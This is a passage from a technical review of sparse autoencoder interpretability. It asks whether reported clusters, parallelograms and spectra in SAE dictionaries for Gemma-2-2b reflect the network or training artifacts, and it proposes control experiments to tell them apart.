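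*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes a different constraint, which forces the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to equal 1. Otherwise, the two vectors can drift apart in ways that differ between runs. TopK autoencoders trained with the constraint on Gemma-2-2b agreed more closely across runs from early in training, and very few latents died. The constraint doesn't prevent absorption, though. In the toy model, the parent's latent and the child's latent both satisfy it for every degree of absorption $\delta$.

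## Can these artifacts account for reported clusters, parallelograms and spectra?

Composite latents, absorption and hedging each leave a recognisable pattern in a dictionary, so we can check published findings against those patterns. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, report the widest range of such findings. Using Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2b, they searched for parallelograms made of four latents, for large regions of latents that fire in the same documents, and for regularities in the shape of the whole dictionary. They compared most of the results with some form of chance:

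| Finding | Baseline | What the baseline excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelograms | None | Nothing |
| Latents that fire in the same documents lie in the same region | Shuffled labels and random directions | That firing and position are unrelated |
| Decoder directions vary much more along some axes than others | A cloud of points with the same spread in every direction | That the directions are spread evenly |
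| Nearest neighbours are unusually close | A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance | That the unequal spread alone explains the closeness |

None of these baselines is a second dictionary trained on the same activations with a different size, L0 or seed. A pattern that came entirely from SAE training would pass all of them. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms. Only the spectrum has had a follow-up with other dictionaries, so most arguments about causes rest on worked examples rather than measurement.

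### Parallelograms

In some word embeddings, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. If two steps point the same way but differ in length, the shape is a trapezoid. Li and colleagues call both shapes crystals. They searched for crystals by computing the pairwise differences between decoder directions and grouping them with k-means. Each group should correspond to one relation, such as the step from a country to its capital, but they found "mostly noise".

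To find out why, they examined the activations instead of the dictionary, in an early layer where many latents correspond to single tokens. The shapes were also poor in the activations for word pairs from an existing collection of relations. Part of the problem was word length, which accounted for the largest variation among the differences between paired words. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", and this moves one corner of the shape out of place. They removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which keeps the directions along which labelled groups differ most, relative to the spread within each group. The parallelograms and trapezoids then became much clearer.

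That improvement doesn't involve an SAE, so dictionary artifacts can't explain it. But LDA uses the labels, and with fewer labelled differences than dimensions, it can shrink every group to a single point even if the vectors are random. Li and colleagues don't report testing LDA on word pairs that were not used to fit it, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to new words.

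Clear parallelograms in a *dictionary* would be harder to interpret, because composite latents form them automatically, as in the earlier example of colours and shapes. To count them, suppose the network has ten features $\mathbf{a}_1, \dots, \mathbf{a}_{10}$ and ten features $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_{10}$, all perpendicular, and every input has one of each kind. An SAE can learn 100 composite latents, one for each sum $\mathbf{a}_i + \mathbf{b}_j$. Then

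$$(\mathbf{a}_1 + \mathbf{b}_1) - (\mathbf{a}_1 + \mathbf{b}_2) = \mathbf{b}_1 - \mathbf{b}_2 = (\mathbf{a}_2 + \mathbf{b}_1) - (\mathbf{a}_2 + \mathbf{b}_2)$$

Any two of the $\mathbf{a}$'s and any two of the $\mathbf{b}$'s give an exact parallelogram, which makes 45 × 45 = 2,025 of them. An SAE that learns the 20 features separately from the same network has none, because each corner of a parallelogram is a linear combination of the other three, which is impossible for four perpendicular vectors.

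Composites can also produce trapezoids. If the network represents blue twice as strongly as red, the unit-length directions for "red square" and "red circle" differ by a vector of length 1, while those for "blue square" and "blue circle" differ by a parallel vector of length 0.63.

There is good reason to think SAEs learn such sums. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, found them in networks with a few known features, and the meta-SAEs described earlier broke many GPT-2 latents into shared parts. A reader of the toy-model study adds that it may be impossible to tell from the activations which directions the experimenter started from. For example, if two features always occur together with equal strength, the data contain only their sum.

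If the network represents "queen" as "royal" plus "female", its activations for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" form a parallelogram. An ideal dictionary has one latent for "royal" and one for "female", and these don't form a parallelogram. A search for parallelograms among the latents can therefore return noise even if the dictionary is good and the network represents shared relations.

Some of the noise may come from the search method. In a dictionary of perpendicular latents, the differences $\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{a}$ have a cosine of 0.5 just because both contain $\mathbf{a}$. With 16,384 latents, each latent appears in 16,383 differences, so k-means is strongly biased toward forming clusters around single latents. A relation with 50 word pairs would be easy to miss among these clusters. It is therefore untested whether any dictionary contains parallelograms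 that reflect the network.

### Regions of latents that fire together

Li and colleagues' best-known finding concerns what they call lobes, by analogy with the brain. They used one SAE at layer 12, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41. They ran 50,000 documents through the network, up to 1,024 tokens from each, and divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens. For each pair of latents, they counted the blocks in which both fired with a strength above 1, and then calculated the phi coefficient:

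$$\phi = \frac{B\,B_{ij} - B_i B_j}{\sqrt{B_i\,(B - B_i)\,B_j\,(B - B_j)}}$$

Here $B$ is the total number of blocks, $B_i$ and $B_j$ are the numbers of blocks in which latents $i$ and $j$ fire, and $B_{ij}$ is the number in which both fire. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If two latents each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks, and both fire in 50 of them, phi is 0.44.

Spectral clustering then sorted the latents into lobes using these numbers and not the decoder directions. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The lobes occupied different areas on a t-SNE map of the decoder directions. Like UMAP, t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together in two dimensions.

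To test this, they clustered the latents again by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and measured how well the result agreed with the first clustering. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier on 80% of the latents to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction. Its accuracy on the remaining 20% was 74 standard deviations above the level for random directions.

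These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure the strength of the relation. With thousands of latents, chance agreement hardly varies. Li and colleagues measure agreement with adjusted mutual information, where 1 is perfect. For 16,384 latents in two equal groups, its standard deviation under shuffling is about 0.00006. A value of 0.06 would therefore be more than 950 standard deviations above chance, even though two clusterings with that value put only about 64% of the latents in matching groups.

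The classifier can also succeed when the latents have very little geometric structure. Suppose every latent in the code lobe contains a small component, 0.05, of one shared direction for "this text is code", and the dictionary is otherwise random. The average cosine between two latents in the lobe is then 0.0025, about an eighth of the standard deviation expected by chance in 2,304 dimensions, and too small to detect in a single pair. But the code latents average 0.05 along the shared direction and the others average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.021 in each group. A classifier that draws the line halfway between the two averages gets 88% of the latents right.

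Absorption could easily produce a component of that size, since most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found had a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15 with their parent's direction. Such components are hard to detect without knowing which latents to compare. In the lobe analysis, co-occurrence identifies those latents, and the classifier then finds whatever the latents in a lobe have in common. If latents for specific pieces of code absorb a general code feature to the same degree, the dictionary will have a code lobe.

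Low L0 could strengthen the lobes. Li and colleagues' dictionary has an L0 of 41, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated a suitable L0 of 200 to 250 for this layer, though for a different kind of SAE. If the general code latent fails to fire on 5% of the tokens where a specific code latent fires, then in the simplest case, with one specific latent per token, the average error is lowest when the specific latent supplies about 0.05 of the general code feature.

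Some of the effect probably comes from the network. Hedging mixes features that are present on the same token, but latents in the same lobe often fire on different tokens of a document. Hedging can therefore connect these latents only through something they share, such as a code feature that stays active throughout the document. Studies of word embeddings and small autoencoders also find related words close together without any SAE.

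Li and colleagues found a weaker link between decoder cosine and phi at layer 0 than at layer 12. We would expect this if the network builds up document-level features over several layers. The artifact predicts the same difference, because an SAE can mix a code feature into other latents only at layers where the network has that feature.

Results from outside SAEs provide some evidence that the lobes are not just artifacts of dictionary learning. Their exact boundaries could still be artifacts, and so could their sharpness, which was measured in a single dictionary with a low L0.

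### The power-law spectrum

Li and colleagues calculated the covariance matrix of a dictionary's decoder directions to describe the dictionary's overall shape. The eigenvalues of this matrix give the variance along each main axis, and together they form the spectrum. The 100 largest eigenvalues fell roughly as a power law, with the $i$-th eigenvalue proportional to $i^{-s}$. They would have been nearly equal if the directions were spread evenly.

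The exponent $s$ was 0.47 at layer 12, 0.24 at layer 0 and 0.25 at layer 24. With an exponent of 0.47, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the hundredth-largest is about 9, and with 0.24 it is about 3. For 16,384 random directions, this ratio would be about 1.1. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer dimensions. They also report that the spectrum is steeper for decoder directions than for activations, and leave the explanation to later work.

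The exponent also depends on the dictionary. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the measurement on one early layer of Gemma-2-2b, using TopK autoencoders with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 values of 64, 128 and 256. The exponents ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and larger dictionaries had somewhat shallower spectra. Size and L0 changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

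The exponents for those dictionaries differ by 0.18, even though the network is the same. In Li and colleagues' results, the exponents for layers 0 and 12 differ by 0.23. The Gemma Scope dictionaries for different layers also differ in L0 and in how well they fit their layer, so part of the pattern across layers could come from the dictionaries.

A dictionary can even have a power-law spectrum when the network's features have none. Take 100 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. As a set of directions they are perfectly even, with 1% of the total along each axis. Now suppose an SAE gives feature $i$ a number of latents proportional to $i^{-0.5}$, all pointing along that feature:

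| Feature | Number of latents | Share of the dictionary along this axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.4% |
| 4 | 50 | 2.7% |
| 25 | 20 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.5% |

The dictionary has about 1,860 latents, and its spectrum is a power law with an exponent of 0.5, close to the value at layer 12. (Subtracting the average direction, as a covariance matrix does, changes the largest eigenvalues by only a few percent.) The exponent describes how the SAE distributed its latents, not how the features are arranged.

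The model of Michaud and colleagues, in which an SAE divides its latents among features in perpendicular subspaces, gives a reason for such an unequal distribution. With feature frequencies proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and losses to $n^{-\beta}$, as before, setting the benefit of one more latent equal for all features gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

Common features get more latents, and the dictionary's spectrum follows the same power law if the subspaces have equal dimensions and the latents fill them evenly.

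However, the details don't fit Li and colleagues' data well. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the values used earlier, the predicted exponent for the dictionary is 1.43, three times the one at layer 12. Li and colleagues also found that the dictionary's spectrum is steeper than that of the activations, and the model predicts the opposite. If all features are equally strong when active, the variance of the activations along feature $i$ is roughly proportional to its frequency, so the activations have an exponent of $1+\alpha$, which is always larger than the dictionary's. An allocation that depends on frequency alone therefore can't explain both results, unless rarer features are much stronger when active.

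A related measurement allows another check. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, calculated the leverage of every latent, which shows how much the dictionary depends on that latent to cover its space. If $D$ is the matrix of $N$ decoder directions in $d$ dimensions, the leverage of latent $i$ is

$$h_i = \mathbf{d}_i^\top (DD^\top)^{-1}\mathbf{d}_i$$

A latent that alone covers a dimension has a leverage of 1. If $n$ identical latents cover it, each has a leverage of $1/n$. The leverages always add up to $d$, and a single ratio summarises how unequal they are:

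$$R = \frac{d}{N(N-d)}\left(\sum_i \frac{1}{h_i} - N\right)$$

$R$ is 1 when all leverages are equal. In the example with 100 features, it is 1.53.

Borobia and colleagues calculated $R$ for 24 released SAE decoders and 16 weight matrices from another language model. The values ranged from 1.006 to 1.20, while random matrices of the same shapes gave at most 1.0005. Real dictionaries are therefore less even than random ones but much more even than the example, so it isn't realistic to describe them as containing exact copies whose numbers follow a power law. Latents for a common feature could still share only part of their direction, because the parts they don't share even out the leverage.

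They also compared SAEs trained on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, with SAEs trained by the same recipe on a copy of the model with random weights. $R$ was between 1.004 and 1.007 for the random copy, and higher for the trained model in all ten layers. Fitting an SAE therefore doesn't by itself make leverage as unequal as it is in the trained model. Word frequency alone doesn't either, because common words were just as common in the text given to the random copy.

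The random-network control can't rule out every artifact. A random network has no "mammal" feature for a "pig" latent to absorb, so absorption and the mixing of learned features could also disappear when the network is untrained. Leverage also doesn't determine the spectrum, because stretching the whole space along one axis changes the eigenvalues but leaves every leverage the same, apart from small effects of rescaling the directions to unit length. Borobia and colleagues found that $R$ hardly changed with dictionary size on Pythia-160m at a fixed L0, but the exponents that Peter and Søgaard measured did.

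The spectrum's unevenness is harder to dismiss as an artifact, since something about the trained network seems necessary for it. Li and colleagues also report that decoder directions lean toward the main axes of the activations to a similar degree across the Gemma Scope dictionaries. The value of the exponent and its peak in the middle layers could be artifacts of dictionary settings. To interpret them as facts about the network, an analyst would need dictionaries with matched settings at every layer.

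### Near-duplicates, neighbour graphs and maps

Li and colleagues' last measurement asks whether latents are closer to their neighbours than the spectrum alone would predict. After reducing the directions to their 100 main axes, they estimated the entropy of the cloud from each latent's distance $r_i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour:

$$H = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log(r_i + \theta) + \log(n-1) - \Psi$$

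Here $n$ is the number of latents, $d$ is 100, $\theta$ is a constant added to every distance and $\Psi$ is a correction term. They subtracted $H$ from the entropy of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. A large difference means strong clustering, and they conclude that the dictionaries are strongly clustered.

The logarithm makes this estimate very sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose that $k$ is 1, $\theta$ is negligible and 5% of latents have a near-duplicate eight times closer than an ordinary neighbour (a cosine of 0.99 instead of 0.36). $H$ then falls by 100 × 0.05 × ln 8, or about 10.4. Moving every latent 10% closer to its nearest neighbour lowers $H$ by almost the same amount, 10.5. A similar drop in $H$ can therefore come from a few redundant latents or from a dictionary that clusters throughout. With a larger $k$, only groups of more than $k$ near-duplicates have this effect.

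UMAP and t-SNE have a similar weakness, because both work mainly from each point's nearest neighbours. UMAP typically uses 15. If a dictionary has a hundred close latents for "the", the 15 nearest neighbours of each may all be other latents for "the". The group then has no links to the rest of the dictionary, and UMAP draws it as a separate cluster. If the SAE had used a single latent for "the", its neighbours would be latents for other things, and UMAP would draw it among them.

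t-SNE adjusts the scale around each point until the point has a set number of effective neighbours, often 30, so a group with more members than that can cut itself off in the same way. Both methods also adjust for local density. As a result, an island whose latents have cosines of 0.99 can look much like one with cosines of 0.5.

Repeating the analysis with another seed won't necessarily reveal the problem. In an ablation on an image model and Pythia-160m, *Beyond SAEs* removed a training penalty on similar directions. Measured agreement between seeds rose, but so did the number of duplicates, and the paper concludes that duplicates can inflate agreement. A latent is more likely to have a match in another run if that run contains several copies of it.

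How much this matters depends on the dictionary. Some Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 have up to 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, that many would lower $H$ by only about 1, so near-duplicates probably explain little of the clustering there.

Composites could explain much more. Two latents that each combine two equal parts, one of them shared, have a cosine of 0.5, compared with about 0.08 for nearest neighbours in a random dictionary of this size. Sharing a part therefore reduces the nearest-neighbour distance from 1.35 to 1. If this happened to every latent, and the reduction to 100 axes preserved the ratio between those distances, $H$ would fall by about 30. This is only a rough estimate, because the Gaussian baseline would change too.

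The comparison between layers has further problems. Li and colleagues write that the middle layers are the most strongly clustered, but also that clustering entropy is lower there, which by their definition means less clustering. Their formula for the Gaussian entropy also omits the factor of one half from the sum of the log eigenvalues. This may be only a misprint, but if the code does the same, each layer's result includes half the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, an amount that varies between layers. The clustering result is open to doubt, both as a measure of how the network organises concepts and as a comparison between layers.

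### The case that the structure is real

Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues that the positions of features hold information that existing theory leaves out. Someone who knew which features an activation space contains and when each is active, but not their directions, could build a new space with the same features in random, nearly perpendicular directions. If superposition explained everything about the original space, the new one would be just as good. Mendel argues that a network could do much less with it, citing the circles of days and months, the rich structure of UMAP maps, and feature splitting.

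The circles are strong evidence because of their calendar order, but maps and splitting are weaker evidence. Mendel reasons that if a list of features captured everything important, a UMAP plot of their directions would be a random mess. That holds for the network's features but not necessarily for an SAE's latents. In the example with ten $\mathbf{a}$'s and ten $\mathbf{b}$'s, the network's features are all perpendicular, so their positions contain no information. The 100 composite latents still have a lot of structure to map, because each is close to the 18 others that share a part with it.

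Mendel's argument allows that lobes and neighbourhoods could reflect real structure in the activations even if the individual SAE latents are artifacts. In a space where the distance between two sentences matches how much they differ in meaning, a sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. These clusters would be real, but they would be a consequence of how the space is organised, not its basic units. If training an SAE is a little like clustering, the latents could reflect this kind of organisation without being the units that the network computes with.

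A comment on Mendel's post argues that a full table of correlations between feature directions fixes their whole arrangement, apart from a rotation, so anyone who says the positions only reflect how features correlate can't also claim that positions don't matter. This doesn't explain where the correlations come from.

Prieto and colleagues show that a network can produce clusters without an SAE. In a small test, they gave an autoencoder 12 features whose correlations followed a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it made them perpendicular. In their larger network, trained on Wikipedia text, the months lost their order at a size where the Roman numerals still kept theirs. Real clusters are therefore most likely where a network has too few dimensions for its features, though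 this can vary between groups of concepts in the same network.

Evidence from different ways of training an SAE is mixed. When Braun and colleagues trained an SAE to preserve both the network's predictions and its later activations, the average cosine between nearest neighbours was only 0.04 lower than in an ordinary SAE, so little of the closeness depended on the training objective. But while examining part of a UMAP map at layer 10, they found a direction that the ordinary SAE reproduced faithfully even though it had little effect on the network's output, so a region on a map can correspond to something real in the activations that the network barely uses.

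The case is much stronger when an experiment shows that the network relies on the arrangement. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so co-occurrence could not have shaped the map that the network learned. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it had not seen with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the part of the representation that encodes the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing that part lowered it to 22%. Li and colleagues did not test the lobes this way. They could, for example, have removed the direction that separates code latents from the rest and checked whether Gemma-2-2b got worse at code in particular.

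## Which controls separate structure in the model from structure made by the dictionary?

A control repeats an analysis after removing one possible cause of a pattern. If the pattern remains, that cause can't be the whole explanation. Every control misses some artifacts, so an analyst needs several, starting with those that are easy to run and rule out the simplest explanations.

### Random directions with the shape of the activations

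The uneven spread of activations can by itself make decoder directions look clustered. To test for it, an analyst can estimate the covariance matrix of the activations, draw one random vector per latent from a Gaussian distribution with that covariance, scale the vectors to unit length and repeat the analysis on them. If the matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the cosines between these random directions have a standard deviation of roughly

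$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

The standard deviation of the cosine is 0.021 with 2,304 equal eigenvalues, as before. It rises to 0.11 if 20 axes share half of the variance equally and the other axes share the rest. A cosine of 0.3 is then less than three standard deviations from zero, instead of more than 14.

The covariance for a Gaussian baseline should come from the activations. Li and colleagues used the covariance of the decoder directions, so their baseline includes any unevenness that the SAE introduced.

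*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a situation in which this control would fail. Language models often produce a few enormous values, called massive activations, at a few token positions. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, a single axis held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. For GPT-2 it was 97%. Random directions with that covariance would nearly all point along the axis, one way or the other. A typical pair would have a cosine of about 0.9 or −0.9, so no cluster in a real dictionary would look unusual by comparison.

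The dominant axis also creates an artifact, because several latents can rebuild it together if their other components cancel out, and each training run finds a different set. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 such latents per model, about 1% of the latents that fire, and at most 2.6% of them had a counterpart in another run. If two latents each have a cosine of 0.5 with the axis, the axis alone contributes 0.25 to the cosine between them, whatever else they represent. Removing one of these latents upsets the cancellation, which makes it look important. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in a second run.

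The remedy is to remove the axis from the activations before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The share for whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%, so most seed dependence has other causes. An analyst should also remove the axis before estimating the covariance for the random baseline.

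A pattern that beats this baseline isn't just a result of the activations' overall shape, but it could still come from splitting, absorption or hedging, because random vectors have none of these.

### Networks with random weights

Another control is to train the same kind of SAE on a copy of the network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared the trained network with three random ones. The first had the weights from before training, the second had new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones, and the third was like the second but kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input). As a further check, they fed the trained network a new random vector every time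 a token occurred.

Heap and colleagues had a language model describe 100 latents per SAE, then measured how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activate each latent. The scores for random networks were often close to those for the trained network, especially in larger models. Only the version with random inputs scored near chance.

The latents did differ in the range of tokens they responded to. In the random networks, they tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth. In the trained network, latents in later layers responded to a wider range, which suggests that they represent more abstract properties.

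A random network can produce interpretable latents because it passes on structure from its input. If the input is a sum of sparse features, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$$

This is a sum of the same sparse features along new directions. An SAE can find those directions, and a language model can describe what activates them.

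Gerasimov and colleagues found the same problem with GPT-2. In the network with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed across a wide range of matching thresholds, but automatic interpretation scores could still be high. Unlike those scores, agreement between seeds therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one. Borobia and colleagues' leverage measure also distinguished the two.

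Geometric comparisons with a random network depend on whether it keeps the trained embeddings. If it does, related words start out close together, and a cluster of related latents may reflect only this. If the embeddings are random too, the cluster should disappear unless the text or the analysis produces it.

This control can't detect absorption or other artifacts that depend on learned features, because it would remove false clusters of that kind along with any real ones.

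### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network the same and changed the SAE. In one version, they froze the decoder at random directions and trained everything else. In a milder version, they let training move each decoder direction but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. In a third version, they froze the encoder instead of the decoder.

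The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Probing measures how accurately the single best latent detects a labelled concept, such as the language of a text; guessing would score about 0.5. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
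|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder within 0.8 of random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen, directions match the activations' covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder frozen, directions spread evenly | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Encoder frozen, vectors spread evenly | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The nearly frozen version also scored 0.88 for automatic descriptions of its latents, compared with 0.90 for the trained one.

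The trained SAEs were still better overall. In 30 comparisons across three layers of two models, they explained significantly more variance every time, and they were significantly better at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Each version had only three seeds, so some real differences may have gone undetected. The tests may also be insensitive. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that SAEBench scores vary more than expected when the same SAE is retested with a new seed, and that two of its tests are too unreliable to use, including the one described earlier that removes gender from a classifier.

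The angles between directions in a fully frozen decoder are random by construction, but its latents can still detect concepts almost as well as trained ones because the encoder determines when they fire. An analyst could label every latent correctly and still draw a map in which the positions are random. Good descriptions and probing scores therefore don't show that the angles between decoder directions are meaningful.

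The nearly frozen version is weaker evidence for this. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, and they argue that such an SAE must be combining nearly random directions. But a unit vector can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its start and still have a component of length 0.6 in a new direction. Two latents that start out perpendicular can therefore reach a cosine of 0.36 by moving toward the same new direction, which is enough for a visible cluster. With a limit of 0.95, they could reach only about 0.10 this way. The main point also holds under this stricter limit, where probing scored 0.637 and causal editing 0.681.

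Ordinary training can also leave decoder directions close to where they started. After a tenth of its training, one JumpReLU autoencoder explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but its decoder directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting points. If two SAEs started from the same weights and stopped training at that point, latents with the same index would have a cosine of about 0.64 just because of the shared start. Comparing the final directions with the starting ones takes little compute and shows whether this has happened.

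A frozen decoder is also a useful control for the claim that latents which fire together have similar decoder directions. A latent tends to fire on activations that resemble its decoder direction. If activations for code share some direction, latents whose random decoder directions happen to align with it will fire more often on code, and latents whose directions point away from it will fire less often. A classifier could then partly predict which latents are "code latents" from their untrained decoder directions. The effect therefore has to be clearly stronger in the trained dictionary than in the frozen one. Even then, the difference could come from absorption or hedging, since both change the decoder during training.

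### Sweeps over size, L0 and seed

An analyst can find artifacts that depend on the training settings by training many SAEs on the same activations. Changing one setting at a time isn't enough, because the settings interact. The effect of dictionary size on stability also differs between networks and layers. At layer 18 of Gemma-2-2b, Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the share of stable latents from 68.1% to 50.9%, while the share of unstable latents rose only from 0.5% to 2.0%. Most of the difference was therefore an increase in latents that reappear in some runs but not others, which an analyst might easily misjudge with only two or three seeds.

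L0 also changes which latents matter most. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured each latent's share of the total activation on an input across hundreds of SAEs. The ten most frequently active latents typically accounted for 7.8% of the total, and for over 30% in some SAEs. For GPT-2, a lower L0 went with greater concentration in 17 of 18 combinations of size and design. The dominant latents were also harder to interpret and more often had near-duplicates. A statistic that counts every latent equally can therefore differ from one that weights latents by use, so it's worth reporting both.

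A reasonable sweep would train 45 SAEs, covering every combination of three dictionary sizes, three values of L0 and five seeds. Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 hours per SAE on one A100 graphics processor, so the sweep would take about 540 processor hours. The analyst should choose a set of labelled concepts in advance and find their latents separately in each dictionary, because a latent in a small dictionary may have no single counterpart in a large one.

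If a cosine changes from seed to seed, a single value is weak evidence about the network. If it rises steadily with dictionary size, splitting or composite latents are likely causes. If it falls as L0 approaches a suitable value, hedging is a likely cause. A cosine that stays the same across seeds, dictionary sizes and L0 values is much better evidence of structure in the model, but it could still come from a bias that all the SAEs share. Absorption is the main concern, so the sweep should include Matryoshka autoencoders, which have much less of it.

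### Does the latent fire, and what does it change?

A latent can pass all the controls so far and have the right direction, but still not do what its position on the map suggests. Bal checks for this in small synthetic models whose features are known. Bal first counts how often the matching latent fires when the feature is present, then removes the latent's contribution and compares the change in the intended feature with the average change in the others. Finally, Bal switches the latent on when the feature is absent and makes the same comparison.

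In a repeat of the audit with fixed numerical settings, the well-trained SAE again had two features out of 22 whose matching latents never fired for them, although both matches had cosines above 0.999. In the badly trained SAE, 18 features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.90, and three of the matching latents never fired. (The count of 17 out of 22 mentioned at the start included matches below that cutoff.)

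All five silent matches came from pairs of features that the network stores in opposite directions. Removing these latents had no effect because they weren't active. But switching them on with the correct sign moved the intended feature 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the average other feature. A decoder direction can therefore be used to change a feature even if its latent never detects that feature.

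Bal also tried the audit on a published GPT-2 autoencoder, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative example texts each. Without known features to compare against, Bal used the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Only seven concepts matched a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired. Removing the matched latent typically changed the intended concept 1.6 times as much as the other concepts.

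One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It might represent a real general feature, but with so few texts the averages are noisy, and the noise is largest along the axes where activations vary most. A latent close to one of those axes could match many unrelated concepts. Shuffling the positive and negative labels would show how often one latent matches that many concepts by chance.

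In a large network, a latent's effect also depends on the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and recorded how the next-token scores changed. Few latents changed the scores in one consistent direction. Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few dimensions. Latents involved in copying or following rules from the prompt mostly had scattered effects.

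A latent's decoder direction determines only the immediate change in the activation, and later layers determine the effects of that change. Two latents with similar directions can therefore have different effects if they fire in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues compare the reconstruction without the latent to the full reconstruction rather than to the original activation, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't count as an effect of the latent.

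An audit like this can reject latents that don't work as described, but it can't correct their angles. In the toy model of absorption, the child's latent fires whenever the child is present, and removing the latent has a large effect, but its direction contains part of the parent.

### Back to the activations

To exclude dictionary artifacts completely, an analyst must look for the same structure without a dictionary. One way is to average the activations for each label in a set of labelled examples and compare the differences between the averages. A linear probe can test whether the same distinction holds for new examples. Changing the activation along the direction that separates the labels then tests whether the network's predictions change as expected. The circles of weekdays and months are convincing largely because they pass such tests.

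Even this doesn't always determine the angles between features. In the two-number example, both networks produce the same activations, so the difference between the average for dogs and the average for other animals is (1, 0) for both.

Weaker examples of a feature can show whether "dog" is an addition to "animal" or has its own diagonal direction. An input that is half as dog-like should give (0.5, 1) in the first case and (0.5, 0.5) in the second. This test works only if the feature varies in strength and the analyst has labels for the weaker examples.

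Labelled examples also miss structure that nobody thought to label, and finding that structure is the main reason to use an SAE. A probe can learn a distinction that the network never uses, or one that only correlates with the label, such as punctuation in code. An SAE is good for finding candidates for these tests, but its decoder angles shouldn't be the final evidence.

### A proposed test of the code and mathematics lobe

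Li and colleagues found the code and mathematics lobe in a single dictionary with a low L0, and it has at least three possible explanations. The network's own features for code and mathematics may lie close together. Those features may instead be nearly perpendicular, and the SAE may add a shared component to each latent through absorption or hedging. Or the lobe may appear because latents fire on activations that resemble their directions, as they would in a frozen dictionary.

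To distinguish them, an analyst could take equal amounts of code, mathematics and ordinary prose, and label a latent "code-and-mathematics" if, say, at least 90% of its total activation falls on the first two. The analyst would then train a classifier to predict this label from the latent's decoder direction. The classifier's accuracy on held-out latents would measure the strength of the lobe. Any two latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7 should go into the same set, training or test, because near-duplicates split between the sets would inflate the accuracy.

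The three explanations predict different results:

| Test | The network's features are close | The SAE adds a shared component | Latents fire on what they resemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder frozen at random directions | Much weaker lobe | Much weaker lobe | Lobe about as strong |
| SAE trained on a random network | Little or no lobe | Little or no lobe | Lobe remains if activations for code and prose still differ |
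| L0 raised to about 200, and Matryoshka autoencoders | Lobe stays | Lobe shrinks | Little change |
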